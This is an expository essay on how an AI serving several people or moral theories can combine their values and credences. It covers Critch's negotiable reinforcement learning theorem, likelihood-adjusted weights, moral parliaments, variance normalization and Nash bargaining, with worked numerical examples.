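Suppose the robot in the burning hospital gives equal weight to A and B. For A, saving the insulin has a utility of 10 if the blockade continues and 1 if it ends, and saving the patient has a utility of 4. For B, saving the insulin has a utility of 2 if the blockade continues and 1 if it ends, and saving the patient has a utility of 6. The averages are 6 and 1 for the insulin and 5 for the patient. Everyone starts with credence 0.5 that the blockade will continue, so saving the insulin has an expected utility of 3.5 and the robot should save the patient. Then a radio report raises everyone's credence to 0.9. If the robot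 has already combined the values, the expected utility of saving the insulin is now 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1, or 5.5. If A and B update first, it is 9.1 for A and 1.9 for B, which also averages 5.5. In either order, the robot should now save the insulin.

The stakeholders need to share their current credences in the relevant facts and agree on how the news bears on those facts. If A takes the radio report as a sign that the blockade will last and B takes it as propaganda, their beliefs will differ once they have heard it, and the order may matter again.

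The weights can also change unintentionally. Suppose A gives outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$ utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, while B gives them 0, 0.1 and 1. With equal weights, $x$ beats $y$ by 1 to 0.9, because A cares about the difference twice as much as B does. Now everyone learns that $z$ is impossible. If the AI rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the remaining outcomes, A's utilities for $x$ and $y$ become 1 and 0, B's become 0 and 1, and $x$ and $y$ tie. To get the same result whether it combines the utilities before or after learning, the AI must keep the scale fixed.

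With fixed weights, a party also can't gain or lose influence according to how well it predicted the evidence. When the weights are credences in moral theories, moral evidence changes them directly, so combining views before learning the evidence can give a different result from combining them afterward, even if the stakeholders agree on every fact.

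## 2017 to 2023: letting the weights follow the evidence

A designer who wants the order not to matter can still use ordinary averages if the parties' weights change with the evidence. After each observation, the AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the running example, the equal weights become 0.32 and 0.68, and updating first then gives 0.2, the same as combining first.

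### Why the adjusted weights work

Linear pooling gives theory $t$ a credence of $\sum_i w_i P_i(t)$. When evidence with likelihood $L$ arrives, an AI that has already pooled multiplies this by $L(t)$ and rescales. For each party, $P_i(t)L(t)$ equals $m_i P_i^L(t)$, where $m_i$ is again the probability that party $i$ gave the evidence beforehand. Substituting this into the pooled credence gives

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i P_i(t)\,L(t)}{\sum_j w_j m_j} = \sum_i \left(\frac{w_i m_i}{\sum_j w_j m_j}\right) P_i^L(t).$$

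The left side is the result of combining first. The right side averages the updated credences, using the adjusted weights in brackets.

Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, state this identity for statisticians who share a model of the data but start from different credences. They also show that it is Bayes' rule applied to the parties. If a lottery picked one party, with the weights as the chances, and that party's credences gave the true odds of each theory, then a party's adjusted weight would be the probability, given the evidence, that the lottery had picked it. Evans and Guo interpret a weight as a judgement of how well a party's starting credences represent what it was appropriate to believe, and do not think that one party must literally be right. They take successful prediction as a reason to raise a party's weight.

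The weights change again with each new piece of evidence. Suppose a second, independent piece arrives with the same likelihoods, 0.2 under utilitarianism and 0.8 under the rights-based theory. A's credence in utilitarianism is now 0.5 and B's is 0.059, so A gives the new evidence probability 0.5 and B gives it 0.765. Their weights move from 0.32 and 0.68 to 0.235 and 0.765. Their credences in utilitarianism fall to 0.2 and 0.015, and the weighted average is 0.059. An AI that pooled the views at the start and then updated twice would reach the same 0.059, while one that kept the weights equal would reach 0.108.

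Evans and Guo prefer linear to geometric pooling because, with linear pooling, a group always agrees that evidence favours a theory when all its members do. They count evidence as favouring a theory if it raises the credence in that theory. An example with four theories shows that geometric pooling can break this agreement. Their reason has nothing to do with whether the group pools before or after learning the evidence.

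| | Utilitarianism | Rights-based theory | Contractualism | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's credence | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B's credence | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Geometric pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the evidence if the theory is true | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A and B each assigned the evidence a probability of 0.42. The evidence was slightly less probable under virtue ethics, so both lower their credence in virtue ethics from 0.16 to 0.152. The geometric pool assigned the evidence a probability of only 0.375, so its credence in virtue ethics rises from 0.25 to 0.267. An AI using that pool would report that the evidence supports virtue ethics, even though everyone it serves had found that it counts against the theory.

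A designer cannot get the advantages of both methods by combining them. If the AI applies the adjusted weights of 0.32 and 0.68 to a geometric pool of the updated credences, it ends at 0.13, not 0.2. For the order of pooling and updating not to matter, linear pooling requires weights that are adjusted for how well each party anticipated the shared evidence, while geometric pooling requires weights that are not.

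Adjusting the weights always gives the same answer as combining the views before learning the evidence, so it doesn't help an AI that owes A and B equal representation and should therefore report 0.279.

### Why the AI needs a record

Dietrich remarks that a linear-linear rule violates Bayes' rule even if its weights can vary with the members' current preferences, unless one member supplies all the beliefs. Adjusted weights are consistent with this because they depend on the members' past predictions, which may not be evident from their current views.

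Two groups can hold the same views today but need opposite weights. The members of each group below start with equal weights and then learn that utilitarianism is false.

| | Credences in utilitarianism, the rights-based theory and virtue ethics | Probability given to the news | Credences in the last two after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, A | 1/7, 4/7, 2/7 | 6/7 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Group 1, B | 4/7, 1/7, 2/7 | 3/7 | 1/3, 2/3 |
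| Group 2, A | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 3/7 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Group 2, B | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 6/7 | 1/3, 2/3 |

After the news, A's credences are the same in both groups, and so are B's. But to match the result of combining first, the AI must give A twice B's weight in the first group and B twice A's weight in the second. The pooled credence in the rights-based theory is then 5/9 in one group and 4/9 in the other. No formula that uses only the current views can give both answers. Yang makes the related point that someone who pools only the experts' updated views loses the information in their earlier views about how far to trust them.

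An AI that uses adjusted weights has to store either the weights or the forecasts needed to calculate them. A yearly survey of moral opinions would not be enough, because it would not show what people had expected to happen between surveys. A stakeholder who joins late has no record, so the designer has to choose a starting weight.

### A machine with two owners

Evans and Guo leave utilities out of their theory, partly because utilities, unlike models and priors, cannot be checked against data. Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, included them in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). He considers two parties who might share one machine instead of each building their own, such as a couple buying a household robot or two states that would otherwise race to build military AI. The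 parties differ in their values and in their beliefs about the world, and they must choose the machine's policy before it starts work. Critch asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each judging by its own beliefs and values.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, whatever its colour. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

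If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, although one will get nothing.

No robot with fixed weights can deliver it. Suppose the robot looks at the cake first and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob does. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but Critch checks that breaking the tie by colour still leaves one party with an expected utility of at most 20. The order of combining and learning therefore matters here even for what the parties want. A policy they agree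 on before seeing the cake can give each an expected utility of 27, but a robot that waits and then weighs them equally gives each 20.

Critch's general result covers any finite number of decisions. Let $h$ be everything the machine has observed so far, and let $P_i(h)$ be the probability that party $i$ gave to those observations, given what the machine did. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights $w_i$ for which the machine always chooses an action $a$ that maximises

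$$\sum_i w_i\, P_i(h)\, E_i[U_i \mid h, a],$$

where $E_i$ is the expectation by party $i$'s own beliefs, assuming that the machine also follows the policy later. The machine judges what an action would do for Alice by Alice's beliefs, and what it would do for Bob by Bob's. It also gives more weight to whichever of them has predicted its observations better.

The proof starts from the fact that the machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a set without dents or gaps. Any pair on the outer edge of this set maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. That sum is also the expected utility of a single owner who believes that a hidden coin decided whether Alice or Bob is right about both the world and the goals. This owner's best plan uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each side, which multiplies $w_i$ by $P_i(h)$.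 With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and halving it scores 20.

If the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. If their beliefs differ, the formula extends over time the one from Mongin's work, under which a group's tastes shift from state to state. Critch avoids Mongin's impossibility theorem by not requiring the machine to have both a single utility function and a single set of beliefs about the physical world.

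In one of Critch's two interpretations of the result, the machine settles bets between its owners. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this to a $100 bet between two people on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else that either of them will do, but whoever is holding the money needs it to know whom to pay.

On the other interpretation, the hidden coin is real, and the machine is finding out whose values are correct. Critch calls this unnatural because it mixes claims about what is with claims about what ought to be. In the cake example, the colour red would be evidence that Alice deserves the cake. But Critch suggests that some people may reason this way. Someone who weighs several outlooks like this might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world.

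### The frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small program that follows this rule. It crosses a grid of squares in FrozenLake, a standard test environment. One principal (the paper's word for an owner) wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move has a 0.2 chance of slipping to a neighbouring square. The program calculated its policy in advance from these two models, using an approximation based on 331 sample points.

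When every move succeeded, the program first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 by the ninth frame, after eight successes in a row. The first principal gave each success probability 1 and the second gave it 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the first principal's weight relative to the second's by $1/0.8^8$, or about six.

In a second run, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first principal had given that probability zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero, and the program headed for goal 2. No later observation could have restored the weight, because the program only multiplies it. Geometric pooling lets a party veto a theory by giving it zero credence, whereas here a party loses its own influence if it gives zero probability to something that then happens.

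Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the losing principal would expect at each point, by averaging 100 simulations run in that principal's own model of the world. When every move succeeded, the second principal's estimate stayed high until the program turned at frame 9, then dropped sharply. When the first move slipped, the first principal could see at once that the program would never reach goal 1. The experiment does little more than check the arithmetic. The paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2018) pointed out that the program had access to its exact position, although the theory is meant for partly hidden surroundings, and that it did not learn by trial and error, since both models were given in advance.

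### Losing a say over a forecast

Suppose two towns share an AI that allocates water from a reservoir. They start with equal weights, but town A puts the probability of a drought at 0.1 and town B puts it at 0.4. When a drought comes, the AI counts B's needs four times as heavily as A's, because B gave the drought four times the probability. A loses weight just when it is short of water, even though its poor forecast did not reduce its residents' need.

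Small differences in forecasting also compound. Suppose one party gives a daily event probability 0.6, another gives it 0.5, and the event happens on 219 of 365 days (60%). The first party's weight grows relative to the second's by a factor of $1.2^{219} \times 0.8^{146}$, or about 1,550. An AI that observes thousands of things a day would soon serve one party almost exclusively because their forecasts differed by ten percentage points, possibly about something neither cares about.

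The case for accepting such a rule is that each party expects to gain from it. Critch explained on Filan's AI research podcast (Filan, 2020) that parties will share a machine only if each of them prefers the shared plan to walking away. A plan that misses an improvement for both is more likely to be worse than some party's alternative. If Bob could get 25 on his own, he would refuse a robot that always halves the cake and accept one that bets. But Critch also told Filan that the theorem is not a recommendation, and regards it partly as a negative result because the dynamics it describes can lead to bad outcomes.

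Alice and Bob's agreement is also the kind that Mongin called spurious. They both favour the betting policy only because they disagree about the colour, so the policy fails Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test of shared beliefs. If both gave red probability $p$, Alice would prefer the bet to half a cake only if $30p$ were above 20, and Bob would prefer it only if $30(1-p)$ were above 20, but no $p$ satisfies both conditions. Pivato's condition does not support the policy either, because it applies only to preferences that remain stable as evidence accumulates, and one of them will stop preferring the policy as soon as the robot sees the cake.

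That loser will also have a reason to back out. Critch and Russell note that contracts with implicit bets could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties are still willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. If the loser takes back control of the machine, the winner can fairly complain that the loser had agreed to the contract. That complaint is weaker if the loser did not understand that an agreement about water or cake was also a bet, and it has no force against people who never agreed, such as later residents of the town. One of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that people would consent at all, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

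A party can still gain by lying about its beliefs, although another reviewer liked the rule for rewarding a party whose model fits the observations and thought that this removed the incentive to cheat. In the cake example, suppose Bob is 90% sure of green but tells the robot that he is only 50% sure. With equal starting weights, if the cake is green, giving it all to Bob scores 15 and halving it scores 12, so he still gets everything. If it is red, halving it scores 28 and giving it all to Alice scores 27, so he gets half. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 he would expect from reporting honestly. Alice expects 18, less than the 20 she would get from a robot that always halves the cake. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that the theorem leaves open. Another is the choice of starting weights, since a machine that ignores Bob is also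 Pareto optimal.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she has not, she should want to learn it before betting against him, perhaps by giving up some of her weight in exchange. Critch doubts that people often disagree in this way. In the interview, he imagines two people who argue about privacy from AI systems until they make opposite predictions about whether people will be distressed. They may still mean different things by "distressed". An AI that scored their predictions would have to pick one meaning, and could then reduce someone's influence because of a misunderstanding. People also change their minds by thinking, without any new observation. Critch calls the framework's neglect of this a major shortcoming. The identity for adjusted weights also holds only if every change of view comes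 from conditionalization.

A designer who finds the penalty unfair can use Dietrich's linear-geometric rules, which allow separate weights for beliefs and values. The AI then combines the parties' beliefs into one forecast, keeps fixed weights on their values, and counts a litre of water in town A as much as it did before the drought. The parties give up the gains they expected from betting against each other, so Alice and Bob are back to half a cake each. That seems a small loss when the AI is supposed to look after both, since those gains depended on at least one of them being wrong.

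### Moral theories in place of owners

The penalty looks different if the parties are moral theories and the predictions are about morality. *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, a draft paper by Hänni and Popper (2023), applies the theorem of Desai and colleagues to one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories replace the owners, and the observations include the person's moral intuitions.

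Their model divides each state of the world into an empirical part and a moral part, and makes these main assumptions:

- The moral facts never change, whatever anyone does.
- The person can consider a moral proposition and receive an intuition that it is true or that it is false. The moral facts, together with any systematic faults in the person's intuition, determine the answer.
- The theories agree on all empirical matters, including how actions affect the world. They disagree about the moral facts, and may disagree about how intuition goes wrong.
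- How good an outcome is according to a theory depends only on the empirical part of the state.

Suppose the person has considered propositions $1$ to $r$ and received the answers $b_1, \dots, b_r$. Theorem 3 of the draft holds that a policy is Pareto optimal for the theories if and only if, for some starting weights, it always chooses an action that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\, P_i(b_1, \dots, b_r)\, E_i[u_i \mid h, a],$$

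where $u_i$ is theory $i$'s choiceworthiness function. The only difference from Critch's formula is that the probability of the whole history has shrunk to the probability of the intuitions. An appendix explains why. The probability that a theory gives to a history is a product of one factor for each observation. The theories agree on the factors for empirical observations, so these multiply every theory's weight by the same number and cannot change which action comes out best. Only the factors for intuitions differ.

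For the robot in the burning hospital, a radio report about the blockade therefore does not change the weights on utilitarianism and the rights-based theory. No theory loses influence because of a failed factual forecast, since no theory includes factual forecasts of its own.

Unlike theories, stakeholders disagree about facts. Hänni and Popper suggest thinking of each theory as paired with the single best scientific account of the world. A designer could do the same for people by asking them only for their moral views and letting the AI supply the facts. Town A would then not lose influence because of its forecast, but the AI would judge A's interests by beliefs that A may reject.

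If the starting weights are credences, the adjusted weights are the credences after conditionalization, and the policy amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness. In Hänni and Popper's example, a person has credence 0.2 in a theory on which animals' suffering counts as much as people's and 0.8 in a theory on which it does not count. Eating meat has a value of −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, and abstaining has a value of 0 on both. Eating meat therefore has an expected value of −10, so under this policy the person should abstain. Now suppose the person has the intuition that animal suffering does not matter, and both theories imply that intuition is wrong 10% of the time. The weights become 0.2 × 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.9, which rescale to 0.027 and 0.973. Eating meat now has an expected value of 7.3, so the person should eat it.

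The theorem also counts against rules that do not carry such weights from one decision to the next. Someone who always follows the currently most credible theory may override a second theory when the stakes are high by that theory's standards, and later do the same to the first. A trade would have been better by both theories' standards. Hänni and Popper object on similar grounds to applying Nash bargaining to each decision separately.

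Pareto optimality, though, adds little reason to update for a single person who is uncertain between moral theories. Theories cannot consent to anything, and a person who already has credences in them has the usual reasons to update by Bayes' rule. The theorem does confirm that updating this way never misses a compromise that is better according to every theory.

### Whose intuitions, and how reliable?

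This approach depends on whether intuitions are evidence. Hänni and Popper take the idea that they are from Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). As *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics* explains, Beckstead compares choosing a moral theory to fitting a curve to data, and the more biased we expect our intuitions to be, the less a theory's fit with them should count. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can treat intuition as a faulty instrument for detecting those facts. Hänni and Popper think anti-realists can use the same model if the instrument detects the person's own underlying values instead.

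The theorem doesn't specify how unreliable intuition is. Each theory comes with its own estimate. Suppose that, under the theory that animals count, a person has the intuition that they matter with probability 0.9. Under the rival theory, that intuition is an error. If the rival theory's error rate is 1%, having the intuition multiplies the odds against it by 90. If the rate is 50%, the factor is only 1.8. A theory's supporters can therefore protect it by arguing that intuition is unreliable, but the same argument reduces the support they gain when intuition favours their theory. If the person instead has the intuition that animals do not matter, the odds in the rival's favour rise by a factor of 9.9 with the first error rate, but only 5 with the second. Supporters can avoid this loss only by choosing the error rate after they know what the intuition is, so the AI should record the rate beforehand.

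Another danger is counting the same intuition more than once. Someone who feels that it is wrong to eat meat for dinner will probably feel the same about a late-night snack, and Hänni and Popper argue that the second intuition should count for little. Suppose an intuition multiplies the odds by 9. Ten versions of it from the same source should still multiply them by only 9, but treating the versions as independent multiplies them by about 3.5 billion. Hänni and Popper suggest that intuition might go wrong along a limited number of dimensions, such as how it weighs freedom against order. Once a theory had identified the faulty dimensions, further intuitions of the same kind would no longer count against it. They leave open how to find these dimensions. The question is pressing for an AI, which could generate thousands of variations on one thought experiment in a minute.

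Hänni and Popper's model has one decision-maker with one faculty of intuition, but an AI that serves many people also has to decide whose intuitions to use. If the AI surveys its stakeholders, it may count their views twice, since those views already set the starting weights. If it relies on its own intuitions, its training affects how much influence each stakeholder has.

The starting weights raise a similar difficulty if they are shares of the population, as they were for the robot in the burning hospital. If 60% of people are convinced utilitarians, accepting the intuition against the transplant as evidence, with a likelihood of 0.2 under utilitarianism and 0.8 otherwise, would cut their weight from 60% to 27%, even though none of them had changed their mind.

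## 2009 to 2024: moral parliaments and their rivals, rule by rule

An AI that maximises expected choiceworthiness needs an exchange rate between moral theories. One act may score 10 units above another under utilitarianism and 10 units below it under a rights-based theory, but neither theory includes a way to compare its units with the other's. Even with an exchange rate, a theory given only 1% credence can determine nearly all of the AI's choices if the values it assigns are large enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Several philosophers have sought to avoid both problems with rules modelled on voting or bargaining.

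MacAskill and colleagues allow such rules to be applied to whole plans as well as single acts. An AI that expects new evidence can therefore apply its rule once, before the evidence arrives, to plans that specify an action for each possible finding. This is a form of aggregate-then-update. Alternatively, it can wait for the evidence, reassess the options by each theory's standards, and then apply the rule, which is update-then-aggregate. Whether the two methods lead to the same choice depends on the rule and on whether the evidence is factual or moral.

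### From Bostrom's parliament to Rethink Priorities' tool

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, published the idea of a moral parliament in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person follows the option with the most votes. While they bargain, the delegates mistakenly believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a bloc with 51% has a reason to make concessions.

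In Bostrom's example, a person assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. The parliament might have that person give part of their income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction, and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates get their way on the issue that matters most to them by giving up their influence on other issues. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it left much unspecified.

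Later writers specified the moral parliament's rules differently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with a standard formula from economics for the outcome of bargaining. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, keep voting and favour proportional chances voting, in which delegates negotiate and cast votes, and each option then wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Like Bostrom, they suggest that the delegates could expect this lottery to decide the outcome, while the option with the most votes actually wins.

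Newberry and Ord compare the rules using the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30% in one that also counts vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a duty never to eat pork. My Favourite Theory, which follows the theory with the highest credence, recommends the pork pie. My Favourite Option, which chooses the option most likely to be permissible, recommends the linguine, because two theories with a combined credence of 50% permit it. Newberry and Ord think that both a parliament and maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably recommend the curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it.

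The *Moral Parliament Tool*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, lets users try several rules for combining moral views on 19 hypothetical charities. Its delegates represent worldviews, which combine a moral theory with an attitude to risk. The tool uses the user's factual assumptions to score each charity by each worldview's standards, then applies the chosen rule. A user who changes a factual assumption and reruns the tool is therefore updating before aggregating.

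Rethink Priorities filled the parliament with delegates based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided the money between two of nine projects, shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI. Ranked choice voting favoured shrimp welfare, and Nash bargaining spread the money widely. The rules also responded differently to facts. When all the worldviews were equally represented, multiplying the supposed impact of a campaign about existential threats by ten made it a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting, in which delegates can approve any number of options.

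### One set of weights for every decision

Hänni and Popper apply Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories instead of people. A decision-maker who maximises expected value and respects the theories' unanimous preferences must then maximise a weighted sum of their choiceworthiness functions, with no negative weights. This barely restricts any single decision, because if one option is better on one theory and worse on another, some weights favour it and others favour its rival. But one set of weights must account for all the decisions.

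With factual evidence, as with stakeholders who share the facts, the order of combining and learning makes no difference if the weights are the same whichever report arrives. But if a rule bases the weights on the available options, a report that changes those options or their stakes can also change the weights.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness passes the test when the exchange rate is fixed, because its weights are the credences. Hänni and Popper add that, for a single decision, any rule that satisfies the theorem is a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness with suitably chosen credences or exchange rates.

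Moral evidence has to change the weights, because it changes the credences. The two orders still agree if the planner expects that change. Let $p_i$ be the credence in theory $i$, $u_i$ its choiceworthiness function, $P_i(e)$ the probability of report $e$ if that theory is true, and $\pi(e)$ the act that plan $\pi$ prescribes after that report. Then

$$\sum_i p_i \sum_e P_i(e)\,u_i(\pi(e)) = \sum_e P(e) \sum_i P(i \mid e)\,u_i(\pi(e)).$$

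The left side is the plan's expected choiceworthiness before the evidence arrives. The right side uses the updated credences $P(i \mid e)$, the likelihood-adjusted weights for theories.

A planner could still go wrong by using the same probability for the evidence under both theories. In the running example, the AI starts with credence 0.5 in utilitarianism, and the utilitarian act is 3 units better on that theory and 1 unit worse on the other. The intuition against the transplant has likelihood 0.2 if utilitarianism is true and 0.8 if the other theory is. Planning to do the act after that intuition therefore adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or −0.1, to the plan's expected value, so the AI should plan not to do it. It would make the same decision after having the intuition, when its credence in utilitarianism would be 0.2. But if the planner uses the intuition's overall probability, 0.5,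 for both theories, the contribution is +0.5, and the AI would plan to do the act as though the intuition were no evidence at all.

### Rescaling theories by their variance

Many writers doubt that a non-arbitrary exchange rate between moral theories exists. Newberry and Ord report a proposal from Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord to calculate one. It rescales the theories so that each theory's numbers have the same variance across the options (the average squared distance from their mean), then maximises expected choiceworthiness. The rescaling is meant to give every theory equal influence before the credences are applied.

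The result depends on which options go into the calculation. Suppose an AI has credence 0.55 in theory 1 and 0.45 in theory 2, and two states of the world are equally likely. On theory 1, option $a$ is better than option $b$ by 1 unit in both states. On theory 2, $b$ is better by 9 units in state 1 and by 1 unit in state 2.

If the AI waits until it knows the state, it has two options. Equalising the variances of two options makes the gap between them the same size on both theories, so the AI always follows the theory with the higher credence. It chooses $a$ in both states.

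If it settles on a plan beforehand, it has four options. The table gives each plan's expected value on each theory, with each theory's worst plan set to zero. The last column is the sum of the rescaled values, weighted by credence.

| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Rescaled total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ in both states | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| $a$ in state 1, $b$ in state 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
| $b$ in state 1, $a$ in state 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
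| $b$ in both states | 0 | 5 | −0.28 |

The best plan is $b$ in state 1 and $a$ in state 2. Rescaling over plans keeps the information that, on theory 2, much more is at stake in state 1 than in state 2. Rescaling after the news loses this information because it makes differences of 9 units and 1 unit the same size. The news was purely factual and didn't change anyone's credence in either theory.

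Learning whether an option is available can have the same effect, even if no one would choose that option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether all sentient animals matter or only humans do.

| Application | All animals matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
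| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credence in each theory, variance rescaling over the first three applications favours the disease project. Adding the rat research makes the variance on the first theory about 48 times as large. This shrinks that theory's rescaled differences between the other three applications, and the cash transfers come out slightly ahead. If the rat researchers might withdraw, the grant-maker's choice could therefore depend on whether it rescales before or after they do.

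Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only among options that no other option beats on every theory. That removes the effect of the rat research, but not the difference between $a$ and $b$ above, where no other plan is at least as good as the recommended one on both theories. A more thorough fix is to calculate the exchange rate once, over a broad list of options the AI might face, and keep it. The order then makes no difference, but this requires someone to write the list.

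### Nash bargaining

The formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take from economics is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. It needs no exchange rate. It needs a breakdown point $d$ instead, which says how good the outcome would be on each theory if the bargaining failed. The solution is the option that maximises the product of the theories' gains over that point, each raised to the power of the credence in the theory:

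$$\prod_i (u_i - d_i)^{p_i}.$$

Doubling one theory's units multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so it does not change which option is best. The breakdown point matters more. A theory on which breakdown would be disastrous has a weak bargaining position, because its delegates will accept almost anything to avoid it. But moral theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possible breakdown points, which are the worst available outcome on each theory, doing nothing, and letting a randomly chosen delegate decide.

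Hänni and Popper use two sets of options to show why the timing of the bargaining matters. Each pair of numbers gives an option's value on theory 1 and theory 2. The AI has equal credence in the two theories and can choose by lottery. If bargaining breaks down, the outcome is worth (0, 0). In the first set, the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss, worth (0.5, 0.5). In the second set, the options are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the solution is again a fair coin toss, now worth (1, 0.5).

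Suppose the two sets are equally likely to arise, and the AI will soon learn which one it faces. If the delegates bargain after the AI learns this, the average result is (0.75, 0.5). If they bargain beforehand, they can agree to choose the option that is best on theory 2 from the first set and the option that is best on theory 1 from the second. This plan averages (1, 0.5), which is better on theory 1 and no worse on theory 2. It is also the Nash solution for whole plans, because the product of its two values is larger than that of any other plan.

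Hänni and Popper use the two sets to show that Nash bargaining does not satisfy Harsanyi's theorem across decisions. The coin toss is best in the first set only if the theories have equal weights, and in the second only if theory 2 has twice the weight of theory 1. No weights fit both sets unless they are all zero.

Another way to see the problem is to take logarithms, which leaves the best option unchanged. Write $g_i(s)$ for the gain on theory $i$ in state $s$. Before the news, the delegates maximise the first expression below. After it, they maximise the sum over theories separately in each state, which comes to the same thing as maximising the second:

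$$\sum_i p_i \log\Big(\sum_s P(s)\,g_i(s)\Big), \qquad \sum_s P(s) \sum_i p_i \log g_i(s).$$

The logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms. Maximising expected choiceworthiness uses no logarithms, so the two expressions are equal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options, and breakdown is as bad on each theory as its less favoured option, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives each theory's favoured option a chance equal to the credence in that theory. But the result of the lottery is also factual evidence. If the AI runs the lottery, sees the result and then bargains again with both options still open, the Nash solution is another lottery. To act at all, an AI that uses Nash bargaining has to treat at least some of its earlier decisions as settled.

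Bundling decisions together can matter as much as timing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million to either extinction prevention or homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The choice about the money matters much more than the choice about killing under total utilitarianism, and much less under common-sense morality.

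| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to preventing extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under Nash bargaining, if Jenny takes the two decisions separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected value is 0 on both theories. If she takes them together, she lets two die and gives the money to preventing extinction, which is worth 9 on both. So an AI that makes its decisions one at a time may do much worse by every theory, even when no new evidence is coming.

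### One draw or many

Proportional chances voting also uses a lottery. An AI can draw a delegate once and let that delegate choose the whole plan, or it can draw again at each step, after any new evidence arrives.

If the delegates make no deals and the decisions are independent of one another, facts alone give no reason to prefer either method. In Hänni and Popper's two sets of options, both methods are worth (0.75, 0.5) on average, though the outcomes vary more with a single draw because one theory controls every decision.

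But decisions often build on each other. Suppose an AI funds projects in two rounds, and a hospital or a nature reserve is useful only if it is funded in both. Theory 1 favours the hospital and theory 2 the reserve, and the AI gives them equal credence. If it draws one theory at random and follows it in both rounds, it always completes one project, and each has a one-half chance of being chosen. If it draws again in the second round, each project's chance of being completed falls to a quarter, and half the time both are left unfinished and useless.

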